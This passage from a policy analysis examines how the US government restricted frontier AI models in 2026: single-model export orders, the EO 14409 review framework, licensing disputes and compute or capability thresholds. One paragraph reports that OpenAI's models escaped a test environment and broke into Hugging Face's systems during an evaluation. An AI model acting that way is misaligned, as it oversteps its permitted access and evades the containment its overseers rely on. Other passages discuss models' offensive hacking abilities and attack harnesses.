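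Mythos led its closed rivals by roughly three to seven months, depending on the test. That lead is short enough to support the argument for general rules, since a legislature would struggle to pass a law in that time. But all of this evidence is about hacking. A capability that depended on rare data or specialised training, as some biological ones might, could stay with one developer for longer.

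### What an order on one model misses

By definition, an order naming one model does not cover equally capable ones. How much this matters depends on whether the government follows up, as it did in June, when officials restricted Fable and two weeks later asked OpenAI to hold back GPT-5.6. Governing by a series of orders can work while only a few companies build such models and all of them want good relations with Washington. But it offers no protection against a developer if officials have not yet noticed its new model. ARI makes a similar point about Anthropic's own restraint with Mythos, which did not bind the next company.

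A model's name is also a poor guide to what it can do. AISI's results for Mythos Preview changed noticeably between checkpoints, although the name stayed the same. Booz Allen found that Claude Sonnet scored only 13 by itself but performed comparably to Mythos when testers connected it to an attack harness, which is software that links a model to hacking tools and keeps it working towards a goal. An order restricting Mythos would not have covered that combination. A general rule might also miss it if testers measured Sonnet without the harness.

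General rules can apply to developers instead of models. In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) argue that statutes should cover large AI developers. Such a statute would cover a large developer's dangerous model whatever its name, but not a small company's.

### Criteria that nobody has announced

Former advisers to the Trump and Biden administrations have made much the same complaint about how the government restricts AI models. Dean Ball, who had advised the Trump administration on AI, called its April request about Mythos "an informal, highly improvised licensing regime". Transformer's *Government control of AI has begun*, which quotes him, argues that the government had good reason to be involved but notes that it had neither specific legal authority nor a threshold for acting. In June, Saif Khan, a technology adviser under President Biden,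 criticised an "opaque, almost vibes-based system". PYMNTS's *Tech Companies Scramble to Respond to Shifting White House AI Policies* (2026) relays this from Politico, along with his claim that new releases had almost completely stopped. That claim was soon out of date, because Fable and GPT-5.6 were both public within two weeks.

Companies could not rely even on the government's written statements. The Center for American Progress, a think tank, points out that Executive Order 14409, signed on 2 June, said it did not authorise "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". Ten days later, Commerce imposed its licence requirement on Anthropic. After that requirement ended, Fortune (2026) still described American policy as essentially a licensing regime that officials denied existed.

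Industry representatives told Politico that they hesitated to press the White House for answers because they feared being put under export controls themselves. Paul Lekas of the Software & Information Industry Association, a trade group that represents some of the leading AI companies, said there was a "real need for a formal process". Trade groups do not usually ask for more procedure, but this one seems to have preferred it to uncertainty.

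Favouritism is harder to establish. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* voices the suspicion, shared by Senator Warner, that hostility to Anthropic lay behind the Fable order. The later request to OpenAI counts against that reading, but Anthropic received an order backed by criminal penalties. Without published criteria, outsiders cannot tell whether the models or the companies' relations with the White House explain the difference. The evidence shows that favouritism was possible but does not prove that it occurred.

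All these complaints are about secrecy, and a general framework can be secret too. Commerce could have published its reasons for restricting Fable and the conditions for lifting the order, and the order would still have covered only one company's models. Conversely, the law firm Paul, Weiss notes that the benchmarks under the June executive order will be classified and may never become public. A developer facing a classified threshold knows that its rivals face the same one, but it cannot check its own model against the threshold before spending money on a launch. The case for publishing criteria is therefore stronger than the case for making them general.

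### Rules, standards and tests that wear out

*Rules Versus Standards* (Kaplow, 1992) distinguishes the two kinds of law by when their content is decided. Lawmakers decide the content of a rule before anyone acts, whereas an official or judge decides the content of a standard afterwards, in a particular case. For example, a speed limit is a rule, while a ban on driving unreasonably fast is a standard.

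One example of a rule in AI is the 2023 executive order's requirement that developers report any model trained with more than 10^26 operations. A company could calculate before training whether a model would exceed that threshold. The export regulation that Commerce used against Fable is a standard, because it leaves officials to decide when a risk is "unacceptable". Anthropic did not learn how they would apply it to Fable until three days after launch.

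Kaplow compares the costs of rules and standards. Rules usually cost more to write, because someone has to work out the answers in advance. Standards cost more to use, because everyone who wants to obey has to predict what an official will decide, and the official then has to decide it. People are also more likely to do what the law wants when they can easily find out what it requires. On this account, a classified benchmark is an odd hybrid. Officials fix it in advance, as they would a rule, but developers still have to predict what it requires, which is the main disadvantage of a standard for them.

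Writing a general rule is worth the effort when it will apply to many similar cases. In April, when Mythos looked like an exception, it was doubtful that there would be many. That is much less doubtful now that several developers have models with comparable abilities and expect to release better ones.

But the cases do not stay similar. Stanford University's 2026 AI Index, quoted in Axios' *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests* (2026), warned that "evaluations intended to be challenging for years are saturated in months". AISI's suite of short hacking tasks has this problem. Mythos Preview solved all six of the longest tasks every time, even with a tight limit on how much text it could process. Without the limit, models succeed so often that the institute cannot calculate how long a task they can handle. The Zero Energy range took five months to design, build and secure, and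 OpenAI's models beat it the first time the institute tried them. In *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026), the institute's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, says, "We expected this range to hold for a lot longer."

This is a serious problem for anyone who wants to write a named test into law, but it is less serious for general rules than it looks. A threshold test only has to show whether a model has crossed the line, not how far above it the model is. Zero Energy did that very well. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt, while GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all eleven runs that finished. Once every new frontier model passes, the test will be less useful, and officials will need a harder one to identify which models deserve most attention.

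A law could therefore fix the parts that do not change with each model, such as who must notify the government, how long a review may take and who decides, and let an agency replace the tests. *From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) recommends a version of this. It proposes starting mostly with broad principles, such as a duty to make frontier systems safe and secure, having regulators and third parties watch closely how developers comply, and writing more specific rules as knowledge improves. For the first few years, developers would get less of the certainty that Lekas was asking for.

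Usable criteria are possible if "usable" means a fixed procedure with tests that officials regularly replace. Probably no one can write a list of dangerous capabilities and scores that stays valid for five years.

### Whether the state can do the work

Khan went too far in saying that the administration had dismissed the risks for so long that it had done "no preparatory work, no hiring of experts". Government testers had completed dozens of evaluations by then, though their office was small and had little say in June's decisions. The UK gives more reason for optimism. AISI built Zero Energy with a specialist security firm, SpecterOps, and the country's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design. This shows that a government can learn to test frontier models well. But deciding what to do about the results when a company ready to launch a product disagrees takes different skills and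 more legal authority.

Schuett and colleagues assume that regulators have limited expertise and limited access to information. They think such regulators are better at judging whether a company's own safety practices are adequate than at prescribing practices in detail. This is plausible, although a regulator that relies on companies to explain their safety measures may come to share the companies' view of the risks. Schuett and colleagues also assume that developers' incentives differ from the public interest, so they want close oversight from the beginning.

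There is also a legal obstacle. In *Governing AI R&D*, Mark and Scher (2025) argue that an American agency would need new legislation before it could require approval for models. Under the major questions doctrine, courts expect Congress to clearly authorise decisions of great economic or political importance. Mark and Scher warn that even with a statute, ordinary administrative procedure may be too slow for AI.

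Doubts about the state's competence apply to single-model orders too. Officials who cannot evaluate a model under a general framework will not evaluate it better when they have only an afternoon to decide on an order. But a badly run general review could do more damage, because it could delay every frontier model in the country. The bad order on Fable took two models offline for less than three weeks.

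### The case for restricting one model at a time

Single-model orders are fast. Commerce restricted Fable about a day after Amazon's chief executive raised the matter at the White House, while BIS formally removed the AI Diffusion Rule eighteen months after announcing that it would. That speed would matter a great deal if a model really let strangers attack banks or power stations.

Single-model orders also suit hazards that nobody foresaw. Someone drafting a rule in 2025 is unlikely to have anticipated a model that refused to review code for security issues but agreed to fix it. An official can issue an order once the facts are known. Orders are also harder to evade than a threshold of 10^26 operations, which encourages companies to stop just below it, because a developer cannot redesign a model to escape an order that names it.

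Finally, a single-model order can end when the reason for it no longer applies, and the Fable order ended within weeks. A general regime tends to last because it builds up staff and procedures, and companies have already paid to comply with it. Large companies may even come to like it, since they can afford lawyers and testers that a new competitor cannot.

The point about speed is the strongest of these, and the case for general rules does not rebut it. The other points need qualifying. Lutnick's order had no expiry date, and Anthropic had to negotiate its end. Case-by-case decisions can also entrench large firms. Both Anthropic and OpenAI had technical staff working with officials in Washington while they waited for clearance, which a company of thirty people could hardly manage. Flexibility helps officials respond to unforeseen hazards, but it also allows them to act on grudges.

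### Doing without a pre-release regime

Some people want neither general rules nor single-model orders. David Sacks defended the Fable controls in mid-June, but after the request to OpenAI he wrote that the president's strategy for winning the AI race was to favour innovation. "We deviate from that strategy at our peril," he added, in a post quoted in Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* (2026). On this view, ordinary law should deal with misuse. Breaking into a computer is a crime whether or not the intruder used AI, and prosecuting intruders leaves developers free to experiment.

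Stimson Center's *We Can't Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (2026) reaches a similar position out of concern about concentrated power. It argues that restrictions leave a few companies and agencies in control of the best models and divert money and attention from defence. It calls for faster patching and better-protected infrastructure, and criticises the administration for proposing to cut $700 million from the federal cybersecurity agency, CISA. Limits on access also gain little time, because open models follow within months. In *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, Uren (2026) reads a June warning from the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries, as a sign that they too think these abilities can no longer be kept from malicious users.

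If capabilities spread as fast as proponents of general rules assume, restricting any closed model achieves less. Experience so far also gives the sceptics some support. According to Epoch AI, they note that GPT-5.5, which was close to Mythos on many benchmarks, went on general release without a cyber catastrophe.

But a few months may be what defenders need. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* treats the gap before open models catch up as preparation time, which defenders only have if attackers can't already use the closed models. The Stimson Center itself says that the system for repairing flaws often cannot keep up with the reports it already gets, and concedes that a temporary restriction may have been right for Mythos. The approach also works better for software than for other dangers. A company can send out a patch overnight, but nobody can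 make people immune to a new disease that quickly, and a criminal trial after an epidemic would come too late to prevent the harm.

### General rules with an emergency power

Mark and Scher contrast emergency powers, which might let a president restrict dangerous AI in a true emergency, with approval rules meant to prevent such an emergency far in advance. A government could have both. Published general rules would govern the releases that officials can foresee, and a narrow emergency power would let them stop a specific model when a problem arises that the rules did not cover.

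Combining general rules with an emergency power gives up less than relying on either alone. It keeps the speed of the Fable order for the rare case that needs it, while still letting other developers plan. It also makes criteria easier to write, since they no longer have to anticipate every hazard. Officials would still need tests good enough for ordinary cases. If those tests failed often, officials would routinely rely on the emergency power, and the companies would be in the same position as in June.

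The design still depends on dangerous capabilities spreading from one developer to others. If they did not spread, the emergency power would be enough by itself. The design needs published criteria for using that power as well as for routine reviews, because the opportunity for favouritism is greatest when officials act quickly and alone. It also requires a more competent state than either approach does separately, because the same government has to review every frontier model routinely and also recognise, within hours and on incomplete evidence, the dangerous one that its review should have caught.

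## Voluntary review or licensing: the US federal framework

In June 2026, the Trump administration was restricting AI models by name while also designing a general process for reviewing models. Officials call this process voluntary, but critics on the left and the right call it licensing. The possible arrangements are easiest to distinguish by what happens to a developer that refuses to take part.

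### Notification, review, preclearance and licensing

Under a notification requirement, a developer must by law tell the government about a model, but officials have no say over its release. A developer that reports an alarming test result can still release the model the next day. President Biden's 2023 executive order created a duty of this kind.

In a voluntary review, a developer lets officials test a model before release. The developer can legally decline and launch as planned, or take part and ignore the findings. CAISI's testing agreements are the main American example.

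Preclearance legally requires a developer to submit a model to officials and wait before launching it. If they do not object by a deadline, the developer may go ahead. Americans know the term best from Section 5 of the Voting Rights Act, which required certain states and counties to submit changes in their election rules to the attorney general and let them apply a change if no objection came within 60 days.

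Licensing makes release unlawful until a public authority permits it. For example, a company can't sell a new medicine in the United States until the Food and Drug Administration approves it, however long that takes. A developer that hears nothing from the authority can release its model under preclearance but not under licensing, though people often use the two terms interchangeably.

These definitions concern the law, but officials can make a voluntary arrangement compulsory in practice by using some other power to punish refusal. For example, if a city's tax office audited every restaurant that refused a voluntary kitchen inspection, few restaurants would refuse.

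### Section 3 of Executive Order 14409

President Trump signed the order on 2 June. Section 3, published in the Federal Register's *Executive Order 14409* (2026), gave officials 60 days to set up a review process, with the Treasury, the NSA and the cybersecurity agency CISA leading the work. NIST, which houses CAISI, only had to be consulted, so CAISI, the civilian office with the most experience of testing frontier models, started with a minor role.

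The officials' first task was to develop a classified benchmark of models' "advanced cyber capabilities" and choose a threshold on it. A model that passes the threshold is a "covered frontier model". The order contains no other definition and does not mention biological weapons or loss of control. A model that could help a novice make a pathogen would therefore not be covered if it scored below the cyber threshold.

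The director of the NSA decides whether a model has passed, after consulting the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser and the head of CISA. Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026), a law firm's commentary, stresses that this gives the decision to an intelligence agency rather than a civilian body such as NIST. Officials are to share assessments with developers "as appropriate", so they can tell a company the result without explaining it.

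Their second task was to design a voluntary framework with developers. A developer can use it in three ways:

- It can ask, while a model is still in development, whether the model counts as covered.
- It can give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days, on terms that protect the company's secrets and guard against theft and leaks by insiders.
- It can work with the government to choose the trusted partners that will get the model early.

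The early access is meant for defence. In the order, Trump also told officials to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities obtain cybersecurity tools, including covered models where appropriate. The order created a clearinghouse, led by the Treasury, to find software flaws and coordinate repairs. Anthropic had organised something similar for Mythos with Project Glasswing, but it set the terms itself and at first chose the partners.

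### When the 30 days end

In the order, the 30 days run before developers "plan to release such models to other trusted partners". The word "other" suggests that the drafters saw the government as a trusted partner too, and the first to get the model. The Congressional Research Service describes the period correctly, but many accounts, including *'Baffling': White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026), treat it as a countdown to public release.

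Under the order, only the government has access to the model for up to 30 days, then selected partners use it, and then the developer may release it to the public. The order sets no length for the partner stage. Partners had access to OpenAI's GPT-5.6 for 13 days in June and July. If a full 30-day government review had come first, officials would have had the model 43 days before the public did.

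The mistake matters because it makes 30 days look like the longest delay the process can cause, when it is only the longest period of exclusive government access. The period has no minimum, so a developer could offer three days. If a developer skips the partner stage and launches to everyone at once, the period presumably does end at public release.

According to *Trump Signs Executive Order for AI Testing*, a critical post on the forum LessWrong, a leaked earlier draft allowed 90 days. The post describes the cut to 30 days as the only major change from a version Trump had declined to sign because it was too regulatory.

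### What the disclaimer rules out

The final clause of section 3 of the order disclaims any mandatory licensing, preclearance or permitting requirement. The clause limits only the requirements officials may base on section 3, and section 5 leaves agencies' existing legal powers unchanged. Commerce used one of those powers, export control, against Anthropic ten days later.

Section 5 also states that the order creates no right enforceable in court, so a developer that felt forced into a review could not sue just because officials had ignored the disclaimer. It would have to show that the officials had broken some other law or acted without legal authority.

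### The August framework

The deadline was 1 August. Two days later, a White House official said that the framework "was complete by the deadline", according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). But the White House would not say what was in it, who had seen it or when companies would start using it.

On 4 August, government staff went over the framework with staff from invited companies. Forlini reports that these included Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and some smaller firms, and that it was unclear whether the text was final. According to *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (Nolan, 2026), the companies that attended agreed to the arrangement.

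Axios's *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) cites three people familiar with the discussions as saying that the administration did not plan to publish the framework. The White House gave no reason. Semafor's *White House's AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns* (2026) reports that officials nevertheless told the companies they would hold a public event to promote the framework later that month.

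Outsiders know about the framework's contents from people who spoke anonymously. It reportedly covers closed models that have state-of-the-art capabilities and present a national security risk. A person familiar with the briefing told Nolan that officials had not clearly defined "state-of-the-art" or "national-security risk". If that is right, companies have little more guidance than they had in June. "National-security risk" could also cover dangers well beyond hacking, the only one the order mentions in this context.

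Open-weight models are exempt from the review, according to three people cited in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost 'open' models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026). But some of their developers fear that customers will prefer closed models that look government-approved. Even companies that work with open weights were unsure whether they could choose to submit a model.

Officials asked companies to submit models as close to launch-ready as possible. Testing a nearly finished model gives more accurate results than testing an early checkpoint, but it also means that officials see the model only after the company has been using it internally, perhaps for months. In July OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI's researchers traced the incident to early May, when agents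 were being used to evaluate an unreleased model, so a review shortly before launch would have come too late to prevent it.

During the review, officials are to keep the model in a high-security environment and log all access to it, and "employees would be limited from accessing models". Nolan takes "employees" to mean the developer's staff, in which case a company might have to stop using its best model for a month. The word could also refer to government employees, because the order calls for protection against insiders while officials have access to a model.

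No single agency runs the review. Nolan reports that various administration officials will conduct it, though under the order the NSA director still decides which models are covered. This could cause trouble for companies, which need to know whose approval counts. Government testers had worked on the safeguards for Anthropic's Fable before its launch, but Commerce Secretary Lutnick restricted the model three days after launch. Representative Lori Trahan, who is co-sponsoring a bill on frontier AI, wants to give the job to a civilian agency whose decisions people can see and question.

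### Pressure to publish

Five Democratic senators, Kirsten Gillibrand, Adam Schiff, Mark Warner, Christopher Coons and Mark Kelly, wrote to the administration the day before the companies met. In the Office of Senator Schiff's *Senate AI Model Access Letter* (2026), they made nine requests for information and sought an unclassified reply within 30 days. They asked which standards, legal powers and officials would determine whether the government restricts a model. They also asked how officials would tell an isolated jailbreak from an unacceptable capability, and how a company could present evidence or appeal.

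One of the senators' questions was what legal basis officials had for informally requesting changes to a model while hinting at export controls, and how the administration was recording those requests. This may be the most useful question in the letter, because a request made by telephone leaves no record for a court or a congressional committee to examine.

The senators mainly argued that customers may choose Chinese models if they cannot predict whether American ones will stay available. They pointed out that one Chinese laboratory's share price roughly doubled after the Fable order, but this is weak evidence because many things move share prices. Their other example is stronger. A victim whose network was broken into by OpenAI's models had to use a Chinese model to investigate, because American models refused too many of its requests. But that is a problem with safeguards, which publishing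 the framework would not solve by itself.

On 9 September a coalition of 28 organisations, led by the advocacy groups Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) and the Center for Democracy and Technology, asked Trump to release the framework. The signatories of ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) included Public Citizen and Common Cause on the left and Americans for Prosperity and the R Street Institute on the right. They accepted that officials might have good reasons to withhold some parts, but warned that a framework known only to the largest companies could entrench those companies' models, and that Congress could not legislate well without seeing it.

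Smaller developers have the most direct grievance. Stan (2026) reports in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that officials largely left open-source developers out of the preview. A Washington Examiner opinion piece, *The White House gave Big Tech an AI cheat sheet*, compares the arrangement to a race in which only some competitors know the rules. Secrecy may also defeat the framework's purpose. People in the industry told Semafor that companies left out of the briefing might not volunteer for a review they knew little about.

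The framework was still unpublished on 13 October, when Conner (2026) asked in *The Many Open Questions* whether it prevented developers from sharing models with foreign governments. This matters to the UK's AI Security Institute because British testers might have to wait until the American review is over if they count as "other trusted partners".

It is also hard to tell which models have gone through the framework, because the administration has not published a list. A company's statement that it gave the government early access does not show that a model went through the framework, because CAISI's older agreements also provide for early access. Google said in July that it had given the government early access to its 3.5 Flash Cyber model, before the framework existed. CAISI's reports might have helped, but in June officials told it to pause publishing its model reviews while they implemented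 the order, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarised in Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*.

By December the administration had also reached a nonbinding accord with frontier developers. On 3 December company leaders and the chairs of the administration's AI task force set deadlines for four of the accord's goals, according to a Semafor report quoted in Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026). The companies are to hire external safety auditors by the end of December. They have promised minimum standards for AI oversight by 31 January 2027, according to a White House statement reported by the Russian state outlet Sputnik in *US Tech Companies to Introduce AI Oversight Standards by 2027* (2026). How the accord fits with the August framework is unclear.

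### The argument that this is licensing in effect

Adam Conner, who runs technology policy at the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, makes the fullest case in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. Conner argues that several steps together amount to a licensing regime, without claiming that any one of them created it. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, which favours free markets, also describes a "de facto licensing regime", so the charge does not come only from Trump's usual opponents.

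Conner argues that officials make the decisions a licensing authority would make, since they determine the standards a model must meet, who can use it early and when the public gets it. The staged release of GPT-5.6 fits this description fairly well, although a White House official denied that the release needed permission.

Conner also argues that the administration punishes companies that do not comply, and cites the export controls on Anthropic. This premise is weaker, because Anthropic had refused an urgent request to withdraw a model it had already released, not a request to review one. The episode does not show what would happen to a developer that declined to submit its next model for review.

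The argument also depends on Anthropic's experience having influenced other developers. OpenAI may have had other motives for cooperating over GPT-5.6, such as keeping the government as a customer, but Anthropic's experience probably played a part.

Finally, Conner holds that a programme isn't really voluntary if the government punishes companies for refusing and presses others to join. That seems right, and it is why the restaurants in the earlier example would all accept inspection. But it doesn't follow that the programme is licensing, because a licence also gives its holder some protection. Officials usually have to follow a set procedure to revoke it. Anthropic got no such protection when Lutnick lifted the controls on Fable, so in that respect developers may be less secure than they would be under a law that openly required licences.

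### Replies to Conner

Defenders of the administration can point to the disclaimer in the order. Just Security adds that the president could not lawfully have created a licensing system without authority from Congress, and that the courts would quickly stop any attempt to run one. This is a good reply to the claim that the order itself requires a licence, but it is less effective against Conner's complaint about informal pressure, which may leave a court nothing to review.

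A stronger reply is that refusing has no legal penalty. The Congressional Research Service warns of gaps in coverage if major developers decline. In *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, De Mooy (2026) notes that the government has no statutory power to make companies hand over models under the framework, short of invoking the Defense Production Act. A developer can also leave the process by publishing its model's weights, which would be a strange loophole in a licensing system. But this is hardly practical for a company whose business is selling access to a closed model.

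No developer is known to have declined a review under the August framework, so there is no evidence of how officials would respond. But the head of BIS testified in July about the tools available to the bureau, and a prudent company would take that testimony as a threat.

The US review is legally voluntary. For the few companies with the most capable closed models, it probably works more like preclearance or licensing, because they have good reason to fear the consequences of refusing. It is closer to preclearance if developers may go ahead when the 30 days end without a decision, and closer to licensing if they are expected to keep waiting. The framework may specify which, but only the companies that officials have briefed would know.

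Conner also objects that secrecy invites abuse, whatever the process is called. For example, officials could secretly accept the Republican National Committee as a trusted partner before an election and reject the Democratic National Committee. There is no evidence that they have done this. Conner accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate, and wants Congress to consider a temporary power to restrict models, with disclosure and court review.

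### What officials could publish

The government has good reasons to classify the benchmark. If its tasks use unpatched flaws in real software, publishing them would give attackers a list of targets. A developer that knew the tasks could also train its model to fail them and so avoid designation. For similar reasons, officials should not reveal where they keep submitted models or how they guard them. The Congressional Research Service warns that collecting sensitive details of many models in federal systems could attract attackers.

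None of this justifies hiding the whole framework. An attacker learns nothing useful from the name of the official who decides, the length of each stage or the procedure for an appeal. Under De Mooy's proposal, officials would publish such rules, a model would be released by default when the review period ends, and the government would have to cite a specific legal power to restrict it for longer. The LessWrong post adds that most employees of AI companies have no security clearance, so a classified process is closed even to many of the people who build the models.

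Whether to publish the list of trusted partners is harder to decide. Publishing it would show thieves which organisations have a powerful model, but Anthropic did name its launch partners for Mythos. Officials could at least publish the criteria for choosing partners, which would make it harder to favour political friends and would let a small hospital or university find out whether it qualifies.

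Officials could also report results without describing the tests. De Mooy proposes yearly figures on how many models the government reviewed, how long the reviews took and how they ended, along with prompt notice of any restriction. Officials could withhold details of a particular weakness until the developer has fixed it. The UK's institute already publishes models' scores on its simulated networks, so a government can disclose much about models' hacking ability without publishing instructions for hacking.

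Setting the threshold is the hardest part. De Mooy points out that export rules have long contained public limits, such as the key length of encryption software or the performance of a computer chip, while the government kept its assessment methods classified. Hacking ability is harder to measure than key length or chip performance because it has no exact unit, and scores depend on the tools that testers give the model. Officials could still describe in plain words what a covered model can do, such as break into a well-defended corporate network without human help. OpenAI and other developers already publish descriptions of this kind in their safety frameworks. With such a description, a developer could judge roughly whether its model was covered, and the NSA could settle close cases with its classified tests.

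## Which models and companies a framework covers

The Trump administration chose a classified test of hacking ability to decide which models its review covers. Most lawmakers have chosen simpler measures based on the amount of computation used to train a model, often combined with its developer's revenue. Ball and Ramakrishnan would rather cover the whole company than decide model by model. Each approach misses some models that could be dangerous and covers some that are harmless.

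### Training compute

The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses "systemic risk", which brings extra duties. A developer can rebut the presumption by showing that the model is less capable than the most advanced ones. California's threshold is ten times as high, at 10^26. Maldonado compares these laws in *AI’s Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* and notes that New York and Illinois now use California's figure, as does a bipartisan draft bill in the House.

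California adds up all the training a developer gives a model. The definition in the California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* includes the original run and any later fine-tuning (further training on a narrower set of examples), reinforcement learning (training that rewards good results) or other material modification. A model that took 8 × 10^25 operations in the original run and 3 × 10^25 in reinforcement learning would be over the threshold, although neither stage is over it alone.

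Setting a framework's threshold by training compute has practical advantages. Among models of the same type, those trained with more compute are usually more capable, as CSET's *Regulating the AI Frontier* explains. Compute is also fairly easy to measure, and large training runs cost so much that a high threshold automatically exempts small developers.

Nobody has shown that models become dangerous at 10^26 operations. No model on the market had reached that figure when the Biden administration first used it in 2023. According to Ball and Ramakrishnan, most supporters of an earlier California bill saw the threshold as a rough way to cover the generation of models after GPT-4.

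Developers and regulators can also disagree about which computation to count. They may dispute whether to include the computation a large model uses to write training data for another model, or whether to count repeated work twice when a run fails and restarts from a saved copy. A model that kept learning after release could keep adding to its total indefinitely. Ball and Ramakrishnan warn that states might resolve such questions differently, so the same model would be covered in one state but not another.

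### Revenue and spending

California's heaviest duties apply only to a "large frontier developer". To qualify, a developer must have trained or started training a model over the compute threshold and, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous calendar year. Legislators first set the revenue threshold at $100 million and raised it in response to opposition, according to the Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee (2025).

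A revenue threshold is easy to check and keeps the burden on companies that can afford it, but revenue has little to do with how dangerous a company's models are. A laboratory with rich investors could spend billions on training before it sold anything and still not count as large. A company whose sales rose sharply in 2026 would not count until 2027.

Spending is a closer measure of what a developer can build. Michigan's House Bill 4668 has no compute threshold. According to Reason Foundation's *California’s AI law works by staying narrow*, the bill would cover a developer that spent at least $100 million over the past year, if at least one of its models had cost $5 million or more.

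### Measured capability

A capability threshold, such as the one the NSA is to set on its hacking benchmark, is based directly on how dangerous a model is, so it applies equally to expensive and cheap models with the same abilities. But a developer cannot know before training whether its model will cross it.

California has told its Department of Technology to consider three things when it recommends changes to the state's definitions: whether developers can tell before training if the law covers them, whether the test is simple, and whether outsiders can verify the result. A classified benchmark does badly on all three. Compute does well on the first, but outsiders can rarely verify it because developers usually keep their figures secret.

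Ball and Ramakrishnan also point out that if discovering a dangerous ability brings a developer under regulation, the developer has a reason not to look for one. Government testing reduces this problem only if developers have to submit their models, and the US framework does not require this.

### How a fixed compute threshold goes out of date

Developers keep finding ways to reach the same capability with less compute. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) estimates that the compute required falls about sixfold a year. Epoch AI studies such gains by combining the trend in models' capabilities with data on their training compute, then estimating how much of the improvement came from more compute and how much from better software.

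At that rate, a capability that takes C operations today will take C/6^t operations after t years. One that took 10^26 operations would need about 1.7 × 10^25 after a year and would drop below 10^25 after log 10 / log 6 years, or about 1.3 years. A model with that capability would then fall outside even the EU's threshold. If the gain were only threefold a year, the same drop would still take only about 2.1 years.

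This would not by itself put the newest models below a fixed threshold, because leading developers might keep increasing their compute. But the threshold would miss models that reproduce older abilities with less compute, and some of those abilities are still dangerous. It would also cover more ordinary models as computing gets cheaper. Grok 3 was the first model over 10^26, in February 2025, and Maldonado cites an Epoch AI projection of roughly 30 notable models over that figure by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030.

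By December 2026 the threshold of 10^26 operations also missed some of the newest models. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released that year took fewer operations than that to train, according to its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, as reported in Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026). Some of them had advanced the frontier, according to a post by co-founder Sam McCandlish described in 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). The figure includes reinforcement learning, so California's way of counting would not bring these models over the threshold.

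In California, Anthropic does not have to publish a transparency report when it launches one of these models, because that duty applies to new or substantially modified frontier models, according to National Law Review. Anthropic is probably still a large frontier developer, since "most" of its models, but not all, fall below 10^26. The law would not cover an equally efficient rival that never passed 10^26, however high its revenue.

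Caputo (2025) had predicted trouble for compute rules for a somewhat different reason, arguing that companies were nearing the limit of what they could gain from larger pretraining runs. Pretraining is the first and usually largest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. Pretraining has in fact continued to improve, but much of the recent progress in capabilities has come from better algorithms.

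Since June 2026, Anthropic has recommended a tenfold cut in the threshold, to 10^25 operations, for models from large developers, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). Anthropic believes it trains models more efficiently, so McCandlish expects the change to cover more of its own models than most rivals', which makes the proposal more credible. But the cut would offset only 1.3 years of progress at the rate Ho and colleagues estimated, so lawmakers would soon have to lower the threshold again.

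Some laws make it easier than others to change which models they cover. The European Commission can amend the EU's threshold without a new act. California's legislators removed the attorney general's power to adjust the definition and instead told the Department of Technology to send them recommendations every year. The first recommendations are due by 1 January 2027, and the department stopped taking public comments on them on 1 June 2026, six months before Kaplan's disclosure.

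Some developers have discussed a different measure, pretraining loss, which shows how well a model predicts text after pretraining. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed that companies agree on limits based partly on loss and cross each one only when they can understand and monitor their models well enough. Unlike compute, loss reflects improvements in algorithms. However, Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, points out that pretraining loss does not depend on reinforcement learning, the stage that teaches models to write code and solve science problems. Two models with the same loss could therefore differ greatly in hacking ability.

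### Hard cases

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same underlying model with different safeguards, so they fall on the same side of a compute threshold. Outsiders do not know whether they exceed 10^26 operations. Vladimir Nesov notes in a comment on *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a LessWrong thread, that Anthropic's disclosure is consistent with both having exceeded that figure.

If a framework uses a capability threshold, whether it covers a model can depend on which version officials test. Anthropic passed Fable's blocked requests to the weaker Opus 4.8, so a hacking benchmark run on the public service would partly have measured Opus. Officials should test the underlying model to decide whether the framework covers it, and consider the safeguards when they decide what the developer must do. Otherwise a dangerous model could escape review because of classifiers that someone later bypasses.

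Distillation is harder for compute rules to handle. Suppose a developer uses 10^24 operations to train a small model on the answers of a large model that took 10^26. The small model may inherit much of the large one's ability while staying far below the EU's and California's thresholds. New York's law originally covered distilled models, but amendments in March 2026 removed that provision. A company-level rule would cover the small model if a large developer made it but not if a start-up did. A capability threshold would cover it in either case, provided someone tested it.

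Fine-tuning can add a dangerous skill with very little computing power. When a developer fine-tunes its own model, California also counts the computing power used in the original training, so a new version of a frontier model is still a frontier model. But a company that fine-tunes someone else's model is probably not a frontier developer, because the definition requires the company itself to have used, or intend to use, enough computing power to meet the threshold. Under a capability threshold, officials would have to decide how much a model can change before they test it again.

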